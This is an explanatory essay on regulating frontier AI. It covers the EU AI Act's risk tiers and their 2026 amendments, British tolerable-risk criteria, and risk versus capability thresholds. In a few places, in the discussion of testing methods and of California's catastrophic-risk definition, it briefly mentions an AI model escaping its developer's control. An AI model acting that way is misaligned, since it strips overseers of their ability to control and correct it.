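The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Lawmakers added one during negotiations, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 drew attention to the gap. It requires providers of these models to document them, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model has systemic risk.

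A model enters the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition moves as the frontier moves. To make it usable, the Act adds a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about

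6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is just over the line. With 150 billion parameters and the same data, the total would be 9 × 10^24, just under it. How well compute stands in for danger is a separate question, discussed later.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, despite meeting the condition, because of the model's specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the tier if the Commission finds the argument poorly supported.

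The Commission can also place a model in the tier when its compute is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, listed in an annex, include the model's size, its capabilities and how many businesses use it. A provider can ask for reassessment six months after such a designation, and again six months after each refusal. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier.

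Providers of these models must also evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The Act expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, so this tier covers an earlier stage than product rules normally do. It probably still leaves out a model that a company trains and uses only internally, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research and development before they go on the market.

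The duties in the high-risk tier are much more specific than those in the systemic-risk tier. The high-risk rules set out fairly precisely what a recruitment company must do about data, documents and registration. Under the systemic-risk rules, companies must work out for themselves what their models can do, which dangers follow and what would reduce them, although a code of practice, discussed in the next section, fills in some of the detail. The compute threshold therefore mainly determines which companies are covered, and the duty they then face is closer to a general principle.

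### What has happened to the tiers

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III by sixteen months and was in force by 27 July, six days before those duties were due to begin.

| Category | Start of duties |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
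| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026; until 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marks on output from older systems |
| General-purpose models, with or without systemic risk | 2 August 2025; until 2 August 2027 for older models |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the technical standards, which would tell companies how to comply, were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies. The new dates don't depend on the standards being ready. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, because legislators thought the old wording covered systems that were not risky enough for the high-risk tier. AI that only makes a product more convenient now falls outside the definition, unless a failure would endanger health or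 safety.

Critics disagree about what was wrong with the high-risk tier. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers its demands excessive and calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they delayed the demands without fixing them. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported the opposite worry, that dangerous systems would escape the rules. A system on the market before the new date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that a hiring system launched before 2 December 2027 might therefore stay exempt indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, saw an incentive to launch the riskiest systems early. That incentive is real,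 but many of these systems will probably come under the rules within a few years, because software soon loses customers if its maker never significantly redesigns it.

The Omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. It did increase the Commission's powers over the AI systems that its AI Office supervises directly. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these powers now include inspections and recurring penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

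The new prohibition classifies some systems by their capabilities and safeguards instead of their purpose. It covers "nudify" apps, whose purpose is plain, but also any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without consent, if its provider lacks adequate safeguards. The same rule applies to child sexual abuse material. A general-purpose image generator could therefore be illegal if its filters are poor. This approach suits general-purpose AI better than a list of uses does. It also requires officials to judge how good the safeguards are.

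Outside the EU, the high-risk tier has had mixed success. Fry names Australia, Canada and the United States among the countries that moved towards the European model. Colorado passed a law in 2024 with duties for "high-risk" systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing. In August 2025 its legislature delayed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026, so there was no enforcement record by mid-2026. A Canadian bill on "high-impact" systems lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and Virginia's governor vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's that March. South Korea brought a law with a "high-impact" category into force in January 2026.

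These delays and defeats show that a broad high-risk tier attracts strong opposition before it takes effect. They are poor evidence on whether such a tier would reduce harm, because hardly any government has applied one long enough to find out.

### Arguments for and against tiers

Tiers make the law predictable. A company can read Annex III before it spends money on a product, and a firm that makes spam filters can quickly learn that the law requires almost nothing of it. Burdens also roughly match danger, so a small developer of a harmless product doesn't pay for paperwork designed for police software. Fry reports this as supporters' main claim. There is also a democratic argument for tiers, because elected legislators chose the categories in public, whereas an agency may never publish its internal scores.

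A boundary also treats similar cases very differently. Of the two models in the compute example, the larger has a third more parameters, but only its developer automatically faces the four extra duties. The treatment of the recruitment program changes just as abruptly between 1 and 2 December 2027. All fixed limits have this defect, including speed limits and voting ages, and people accept it because a vague limit is harder to obey. Unlike a speed limit, the systemic-risk tier can be corrected case by case, since the Commission can add a dangerous model from below the line and remove a harmless one from above it. How well this works depends on the Commission's ability to notice such models. The cutoff date for private hiring software has no comparable remedy.

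Companies may also relabel a product to escape a tier. Because classification depends heavily on the provider's stated purpose, a vendor might call its ranking program a "preparatory" aid to claim an exemption. Under the Act, a provider that does this must write down its reasoning before sale, register the system and give the reasoning to national authorities if they ask. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, however it is marketed. These are sensible defences against crude relabelling, but they depend on someone checking the register. A general-purpose developer can escape more easily, because it can truthfully say that its chatbot has no particular purpose. The compute presumption is harder for such developers to evade than a list of uses, although a firm could still aim to finish training just below the threshold.

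Risk categories also go out of date. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas, and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already listed. Adding an area requires legislation. Some users of companion chatbots have come to serious harm, yet companionship is not one of the eight areas. Unless a companion app manipulates or exploits people badly enough to break Article 5, its main specific duty is to tell users that it is a machine, which they generally know. The strongest counterargument is that the Commission must review Annex III and the prohibitions every year, and that legislators did respond to nudify apps with a ban. But that ban will start more than two years after the Act entered into force in August 2024, and a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

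A deeper objection is that risk regulation can overlook individual rights. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that it tends to repair a technology so that people can use it, and seldom addresses whether they should use it at all. She adds that it handles hard-to-quantify harms badly and usually does not compensate the injured. If a hiring program wrongly rejects one in 1,000 applicants because they are disabled, a risk manager might regard that rate as tolerable and move on to a larger problem. Under discrimination law, each person rejected for that reason has been wronged, even if the program treats the other 999 fairly.

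Defenders of the Act can partly answer Kaminski's objection. The Act prohibits some practices rather than weighing their risks against their benefits, and data-protection law continues to apply alongside the tiers. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must treat harm to fundamental rights as not easily reversible. But it must also consider the benefits of the use, and the high-risk duties aim at an acceptable level of remaining risk, so the Act still allows some trade-offs. Rights are safer if the tiers add to individual legal claims than if they replace them.

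Martin Ebers, another legal scholar, criticises the Act from nearly the opposite side. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) he supports regulation by risk but argues that important parts of the Act are not risk-based, because they rest on little empirical evidence, give too little weight to benefits and use categories that are too rigid. On this view the tiers are less precise than they appear, as the treatment of sexual deepfakes shows. Until December 2026 the Act's main specific rule for them was a labelling requirement, and now the tools that make them can be illegal. They moved from the second-lowest tier to the highest within a few months, although the harm they cause did not change nearly that much. Legislators had put them in the wrong tier or had not thought much about them.

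Defenders of risk tiers reply that a tier is a legal category, which needs a sharp boundary so that firms know their duties, even if nobody can measure risk that precisely. Similarly, a voting age of 18 sets a clear rule without implying that people gain sound judgement on their 18th birthday. This defence holds unless an agency treats the tiers as a finished ranking of risks and sends inspectors to products simply because they are labelled high-risk.

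### A general duty, or principles that become rules

A legislature could avoid most boundary problems by replacing the tiers with one general duty, such as taking reasonable care that a model does not cause serious harm. This duty would cover the chatbot in the recruiter's office, a new capability and an accident during testing, without an amendment for each new product. But developers would have to guess what "reasonable" meant until a regulator or court decided, and the regulator would have to argue each case from the beginning. Small firms would face this uncertainty even if their products were harmless.

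The cost of each approach depends on how many cases there are. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules cost more to write and less to apply, so they pay off when similar cases are frequent. Suppose that a detailed rule takes 1,000 hours of officials' time to write and one hour to apply to each case, while a general duty takes 100 hours to write and 20 hours per case. For n cases, the costs are equal when

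1,000 + n = 100 + 20n,

or at about 47 cases. For 10,000 recruitment products, the rule is far cheaper. For a single review of each of 12 frontier developers, the general duty costs 340 hours and the rule 1,012. If those developers release four models a year each and officials review every one, there are 48 cases, and the costs are nearly equal within a year. The choice then depends on how long the rule stays useful before somebody has to rewrite it. (All the hours are invented.)

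*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that frontier AI regulation start mostly with principles, and says the requirements should probably become more specific over time. A principle might be that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", whereas a rule would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities by a particular protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would serve its aim. The two are ends of a spectrum, so a legislature can decide how specific to make each requirement. While requirements are mostly principles, the paper recommends that regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them, and that the regulator's expertise be built up urgently.

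They say this advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. It also assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They accept that more rules might be preferable if those assumptions are wrong.

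The assumptions are in tension. A principle leaves the developer to decide what safety requires, and a developer with the wrong incentives may decide that it requires little. Close oversight is supposed to prevent this, but it takes more skilled staff than checking compliance with a rule, and the EU's two relevant units have about 70 people in total. A principle with weak oversight could be worse than a crude rule that officials can enforce. Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise, but they are also scarce.

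The systemic-risk tier already resembles this proposal, because its broad duties came first and can be made more specific without a new act of parliament. Providers can use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard exists. Providers that follow the standard will then be legally presumed to comply. The Commission can also formally approve a code, or issue common rules if no code is adequate.

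So far, delays have disrupted this structure less than the high-risk tier. The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, while legislators postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The comparison is imperfect because the high-risk rules affect far more companies and also depend on national authorities that were not ready. Still, it suggests that a legislature shouldn't make the start of a duty depend on technical details that nobody has written yet.

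Some duties can be specific from the start. The requirement to notify the Commission within two weeks is already a rule, and lawmakers could set a deadline for reporting serious incidents without a settled science of AI risk. Methods for testing whether a model could escape human control are much less mature, and a law that required one of them now could commit developers to a test that soon stops measuring anything useful.

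## How do regulators decide how much risk is tolerable, and does the method work for frontier AI?

A duty to make frontier AI "safe and secure" does not specify how safe is safe enough. British safety regulators have had an explicit method for deciding this since the 1980s. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published the first version of its document on tolerable nuclear risk in February 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) set out the same method for hazards in general.

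### Three regions of risk

HSE sorts risks into three regions. If a risk is in the unacceptable region, HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are about as small as those people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE doesn't usually ask operators to reduce them further. The tolerable region lies between these two. People put up with these risks for the sake of jobs, electricity or some other benefit, and the operator must keep them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

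The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees Britain's nuclear sites, uses the same regions. ONR stresses in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that tolerating a risk does not mean accepting it as it stands. People who tolerate a risk live with it for its benefits and expect the operator to reduce it further when possible.

For members of the public, HSE sets the upper boundary at a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year and the lower one at 1 in 1,000,000. For workers, the lower boundary is the same, but the upper one is 1 in 1,000. In nuclear safety, the figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 also apply to accidents. According to ONR's *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024), they describe the yearly risk that one individual, on or off the site, will die from radiation from accidents there. They don't measure the chance that an accident happens or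 that the site kills somebody.

The same individual risk causes more deaths when more people are exposed. If 2,000 neighbours of a plant each face a 1-in-1,000,000 risk of being killed by it each year, the plant kills one of them every 500 years on average. A widely used AI model could expose nearly everyone. In a world of about 8 billion people, the same individual risk would mean 8,000 deaths a year, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean 800,000. HSE recognises that a low average risk can add up to an unacceptable total across a population, so it has separate criteria for accidents that kill many people.

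The individual limits also constrain firms less than their prominence suggests. HSE comments that they "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, the yearly death rate among British construction workers was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE expects firms to follow authoritative good practice whatever the risk estimate, and finds that this controls most hazards effectively. Such practice comes from laws, official guidance and technical standards that have developed over decades. Frontier AI has much less of it, so regulators would have to rely more on a numerical limit than they do for factories.

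### What "reasonably practicable" requires

ALARP is a legal duty in all three regions. The boundaries between them are mostly policy, which ONR uses to decide where to direct its attention. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ONR has no formula for "grossly disproportionate", but for high risks it starts from a factor of 10, which comes from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry.

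Suppose an operator could install a filter that lasts 20 years and halves the yearly chance of an accident that would kill ten people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. On average the filter would save 10 × 0.0005 × 20 = 0.1 lives. HSE's benchmark in 2001 was £1 million per death prevented, so the benefit is worth £100,000. A filter that cost £600,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But with a disproportion factor of 10, the operator must install it, because it costs less than ten times the benefit, or £1 million.

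Critics think this test makes nuclear power needlessly expensive. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report by a UK government taskforce, recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. A judge had already called the existing test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", according to *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* by the law firm Burges Salmon. The firm's *Unlocking the future* (2025) reports that the prime minister accepted all the review's recommendations in principle and promised to implement them within two years. The government has since issued nine principles for applying ALARP, and ONR welcomed them in *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026).

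ONR is revising its principles too. The consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), keeps the accident figures but renames the lower boundary the "regulatory focus level". If a credible estimate puts the risk below this level, inspectors should not spend effort seeking improvements. ONR (2026) planned to publish the final version by the end of the year and to update the risk framework once a government expert panel had reported on tolerable nuclear risk.

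The lower boundary is probably the most useful part of the framework for an AI regulator with about 70 staff, because officials can leave alone the risks that fall below it. But they need a credible risk estimate to apply it. ONR's inspectors concentrate on the hazard itself when it is large or when they know little about the risk, and both are often true of frontier models.

### Accidents that kill many people

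For accidents with many victims, regulators use an F-N curve, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Suppose a chemical works could have three kinds of accident. One would kill 10 people and happens once in 1,000 years on average, another would kill 60 and happens once in 10,000 years, and the worst would kill 500 and happens once in 100,000 years. The frequency of accidents that kill at least 50 is the sum of the last two:

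0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00011 per year, or about 1 in 9,100.

HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year, so this plant is within the limit.

HSE's criterion fixes only one point on the graph. To get a limit for larger accidents, a regulator has to choose how steeply the line falls. On logarithmic axes, a straight line through HSE's point has the formula

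F(N) = (1/5,000) × (N/50)^s,

where s is the slope. The table shows the limits for two common choices.

| Deaths in one accident | Slope of −1 | Slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills 100 times as many people must be 100 times rarer, so the limit treats one disaster with 5,000 deaths as equivalent to 100 disasters with 50 deaths each. With a slope of −2, the larger accident must be 10,000 times rarer, which reflects a greater aversion to many people dying at once. The choice of slope can decide whether a plant stays open. The chemical works has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing 500 people, which is tolerable with a slope of −1 but not with −2.

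A regulator might choose the steeper slope because a very large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and governments, so its harm grows faster than its death toll. Someone who thinks each death counts equally, however many other people die the same day, would choose a slope of −1. Accident statistics cannot settle this disagreement.

HSE's limit is a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of an accident with 50 or more deaths, and it applies separately to each major industrial activity, such as one company's chemical plant on one site. If a regulator applied it separately to each of five frontier developers, their combined yearly chance of causing such an accident could reach about 1 in 1,000. If the five shared one limit equally, each could have at most a 1-in-25,000 chance. Separate limits make sense for chemical plants, which mostly endanger different neighbours, but a shared limit makes more sense for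 AI models because all five developers could endanger the same people.

These figures are only illustrative for AI. HSE based its criterion on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and HSE warns that it may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Other regulators have reached very different figures. ONR's upper limit for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people, including those who die years later, is 1 in 100,000 per year. That is ten times stricter than the limit for 100 or more deaths obtained by extending HSE's criterion with a slope of −1.

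### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI companies have mostly avoided such numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A risk threshold caps the likelihood of a given severity of harm, for example at a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold is an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, that triggers required safeguards once a model has it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but left themselves free to define these by capability.

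The main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern the harm itself, whereas a capability may prove harmless because few people want to misuse it or because society has good defences. Risk thresholds also let a company treat different dangers consistently, by measuring cyberattacks and pathogens in the same unit. A company that sets its limit in advance can't easily decide after testing that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And since a risk threshold doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, developers can look for cheaper or better ones.

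The main argument against strict risk limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and while companies know what their models can do, governments know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and uncertain methods make this easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that none of them controls the final figure. The regulator would still have to check the work, possibly by making its own estimates.

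They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on the latter. An example with partly invented numbers shows how this could work and where it becomes difficult. Suppose that a regulator lets AI add at most a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a major biological attack. Suppose also that 100 groups a year seriously attempt one, and that each has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of success without AI. The starting risk is then 1 in 10,000 per year. A model that multiplies each group's chance of success by m adds

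(m − 1) × 1/10,000

to the yearly risk. This reaches the limit at m = 1.1, so the capability threshold would be a 10% increase in the chance of success.

In a laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied novices' success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the same multipliers applied to an attack, the central estimate would be four times the limit and the top of the interval about sixteen times the limit, while the bottom would mean that AI reduced the risk. The participants were students, not terrorists, and an attack involves more than laboratory work. But the trial is one of the best direct measurements available, and a regulator couldn't tell from it which side of this threshold a model was on.

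That is a good reason to let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Capability thresholds have the opposite weakness, because a company can set one without estimating the risk it implies. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and rarely how likely it was to do so, which means their thresholds could as easily be too strict as too lax.

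### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

The biological example used marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds to an existing danger. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this measure for dangers such as cyberattacks, which would exist without AI. They add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

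The right starting point is less clear. A developer could compare its new model with a world without AI, with its own previous model, or with the models its competitors already sell. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 100 in a million, and each new model is allowed to add up to 10 in a million to the risk at the time of its release. After ten releases, the risk could have doubled to 200 in a million even though every developer stayed within its limit. If every developer instead had to measure the total from the original 100, the limit would be 110 in a million, but the first developer could use up the whole allowance.

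If a rival already sells a model with weak safeguards, a second model with the same abilities adds little danger, so its developer may use the rival's model as an excuse not to protect its own any better. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could then behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that new safety practices for frontier AI are often inconsistent with established risk management and may undermine it. Using marginal risk as the only test can have that effect. ONR's limit on risk to an individual covers all accidents at a site, so an operator that keeps adding small risks will eventually reach it. An AI regulator could similarly judge each release by its marginal risk and set a separate limit on total risk. It would then need information about every developer's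 models, which no single company has.

A total limit should cover different kinds of harm as well. US rules for rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which left the permitted total almost unchanged. An AI regulator that set a separate limit for each new danger, without adding them up, would raise the permitted total each time.

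### The EU's acceptance test

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains an acceptance test for models with systemic risk. The test applies to companies that choose to sign the code.

For each systemic risk, the company first defines measurable tiers. These must refer to the model's capabilities and can also refer to its tendencies or to estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, so that the company has decided in advance what would count as more dangerous. If tiers don't suit a risk, the company can use another criterion. The company must also explain why meeting its criteria would make the risk acceptable.

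The company then compares the model with these criteria, leaving a safety margin in case its tests missed some of the model's abilities, those abilities later improve, or safeguards work less well than expected. For example, a company might decide that a model becomes too dangerous when it can guide a novice through eight of ten steps towards a weapon, and set the limit in its own tests at six. The company judges the risks separately and together. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and reassess the risks before going ahead.

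The code relies mainly on capability thresholds. It also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words rather than numbers, and it sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. A company could call a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of mass casualties acceptable if it could persuade the AI Office that its reasoning was sound.

Nuclear operators also choose their own measures of risk and write their own safety cases, but an ONR inspector can compare their results with ONR's published figures. The code gives the AI Office no comparable figures, so its officials have to judge both the company's evidence and the company's standard for acceptable risk. This gives the Office flexibility while the science is immature, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether two companies have met the same standard.

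### Severity without probability in state law

The frontier AI laws of California and New York define catastrophic risk by how much harm an incident would do, with thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. California's definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on that scale in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

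California's figure of 50 happens to be close to HSE's, but HSE attached a frequency to its figure, and neither state sets a numerical probability. An engineer who estimated a 1-in-100 yearly chance of such an incident would presumably call it material, but the definition leaves unclear whether 1 in 100,000 would also be material. California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature therefore defined which harms count but let the companies decide how much of that risk to run.

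California's definition partly deals with the moving baseline. It excludes information a model provides if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly capable AI model, such as those behind chatbots). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that its model's answer adds no danger.

### Putting numbers on AI risk

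Quantitative models of AI risk became more detailed in 2025. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains nine models of cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models simulating experts used scores on hacking tests to estimate these quantities. The researchers then combined the estimates by running each model many times with different values. This method makes the assumptions visible, but linking a test score to a real attacker's success still requires judgement.

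Uncertainty also grows when a model multiplies several estimates. Suppose that a risk is the product of four independent factors, and that experts are 95% sure of each to within a factor of three in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% interval for the product extends a factor of nine in either direction. If the experts instead tend to be wrong in the same direction on all four factors, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81 either way. That is nearly as large as the hundredfold difference between the two slopes for accidents with 5,000 deaths.

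In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. HSE's criterion, extended to 100,000 deaths with a slope of −1, gives a limit of 1 in 10 million a year. The experts' figure without the AI advance is 30,000 times higher. HSE's criterion covers one industrial activity and the forecast covers the whole world, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Either the experts greatly overestimated the danger, or society lives with a risk of epidemics that it wouldn't tolerate from a chemical plant. There have been too few such epidemics to check the forecasts and determine which is true.

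Regulators in other industries also deal with disasters that have rarely or never happened. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a major accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, although ONR acknowledges that rare, severe accidents are hard to quantify precisely. AI developers have no equivalent failure rates. A model's behaviour can change with a new prompt or tool, and a failure that defeats one safeguard may defeat the others too.

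Nuclear regulators don't rely on numbers for deliberate misuse either. ONR excludes security from its numerical framework because an "intelligent adversary" plans attacks in ways that don't lend themselves to numerical estimates. It instead assesses qualitatively who might attack, which targets are attractive and vulnerable, and what the consequences would be. Many of the gravest AI risks involve such an adversary, including terrorists who want a pathogen and criminals who choose the weakest computer network, so ONR's security work is the better nuclear precedent for those risks. Numerical limits may be more suitable for accidents, such as an agent damaging a hospital's systems by mistake, once incident reports have accumulated.

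A rough estimate can still show which assumption matters most, and it may show that a risk is far above or below any plausible limit. But it can't support a rule that permits a model at 1 in 500,000 and bans it at 1 in 400,000. People also disagree about whether probabilities that small should guide decisions at all, which the next section discusses.

### Who should set the limit

AI companies mostly decide how much risk the public will bear, often without stating a figure. They know their models best and can act fastest. But a company receives the revenue from a release, while most of the people who would die in a catastrophe are not its customers or shareholders.

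Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. Regulators also have technical staff and can apply one standard to all developers. But officials may become too cautious, since the public will blame them for a disaster but seldom for a useful product that never appeared. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found an overly conservative culture in nuclear regulation and concluded that the government, rather than individual regulators, must define how much risk is tolerable. However, a government that wants AI investment could choose a lax limit, and an independent regulator would be harder to pressure.

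The way regulators choose their figures is another reason to give elected politicians a part in the decision. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis. As a result, limits on individual risk have converged, but limits on large accidents have not. The yearly probability that regulators treat as acceptable for 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Technical knowledge can't explain a 100,000-fold difference, so much of it must come from what each society or agency considers worth the risk. HSE says its boundaries came from deliberation and negotiation that reflect people's values, and its figure for large accidents began with a decision by ministers.

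A legislature is poorly placed to choose the capability thresholds, though, because they depend on technical evidence that changes with each generation of models. A sensible division would be for the legislature or government to decide, after public debate, which harms count and roughly how unlikely they must be. The regulator would turn those decisions into capability thresholds and safety margins, publish its reasoning, and revise them as evidence improves. Companies would have to show that their models meet these requirements. In Europe, the companies currently write the thresholds and the AI Office reviews them, so the Office would need more technical staff to set them itself. Even then, many of the people at risk would live outside the EU and have no vote on how much risk to tolerate.

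## How should a regulator weigh a catastrophe whose probability is small or unknown?

Suppose that bad medical advice from chatbots kills 200 people every year, and that an engineered epidemic would kill one million. One expert puts the yearly probability of the epidemic at 1 in 100, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000,000. The epidemic's expected toll is then either 10,000 deaths a year or 1. (All the numbers are invented.)

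A regulator that wants a single ranking has to combine the two estimates. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is

(1/100 + 1/1,000,000) ÷ 2 ≈ 1/200,

which gives about 5,000 expected deaths a year, so the epidemic comes first. The geometric mean, the square root of the two probabilities multiplied together, is

√(1/100 × 1/1,000,000) = 1/10,000,

which gives 100 expected deaths, so medical advice comes first. The experts haven't changed their minds between the two calculations. The order depends entirely on how the regulator averages them.

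The arithmetic mean is correct if the regulator thinks that one of the experts is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are guessing at the same quantity and tend to be wrong by some multiple. Both averages also have a weakness. If the optimistic expert lowered her estimate to 1 in a billion, the arithmetic mean would still give about 5,000 deaths, so her opinion would hardly count. The geometric mean would fall from 100 deaths to about 3, so she could almost remove the epidemic from the agenda on her own.

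In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a prize competition essay, Bates warns that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude. Bates calculates a risk of about 1.6% that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. But a regulator that wants to minimise expected deaths can't ignore the less likely cases in which the risk is high, because they account for most of those deaths.

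The regulator can partly avoid the problem by working out which probability would change its decision. The epidemic would kill 1,000,000 people, so its expected toll exceeds 200 deaths a year if its yearly probability is above 1 in 5,000. The experts then only have to settle whether the probability is above or below that threshold. They still disagree in this case, but in others both estimates would fall on the same side.

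A regulator should also consider how much of the expected harm it can prevent. Suppose it could halve the deaths from medical advice, saving 100 people a year, but could reduce the probability of the epidemic by only a hundredth of its value. If the epidemic's expected toll is 5,000 deaths a year, that reduction would save an expected 50 people a year, so medical advice should come first.

### Cost-benefit analysis

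Cost-benefit analysis expresses expected harm in money so that officials can compare it with the cost of prevention. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) recommends that US agencies use it for regulation aimed at catastrophes, as they do for other regulation. In an early example, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. Using the $600 trillion figure, removing a 1-in-1,000,000 yearly chance of extinction would be worth up to $600 million a year.

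Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that governments should spend much more on prevention even if they count only people alive today. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next 100 years, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is

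0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83,

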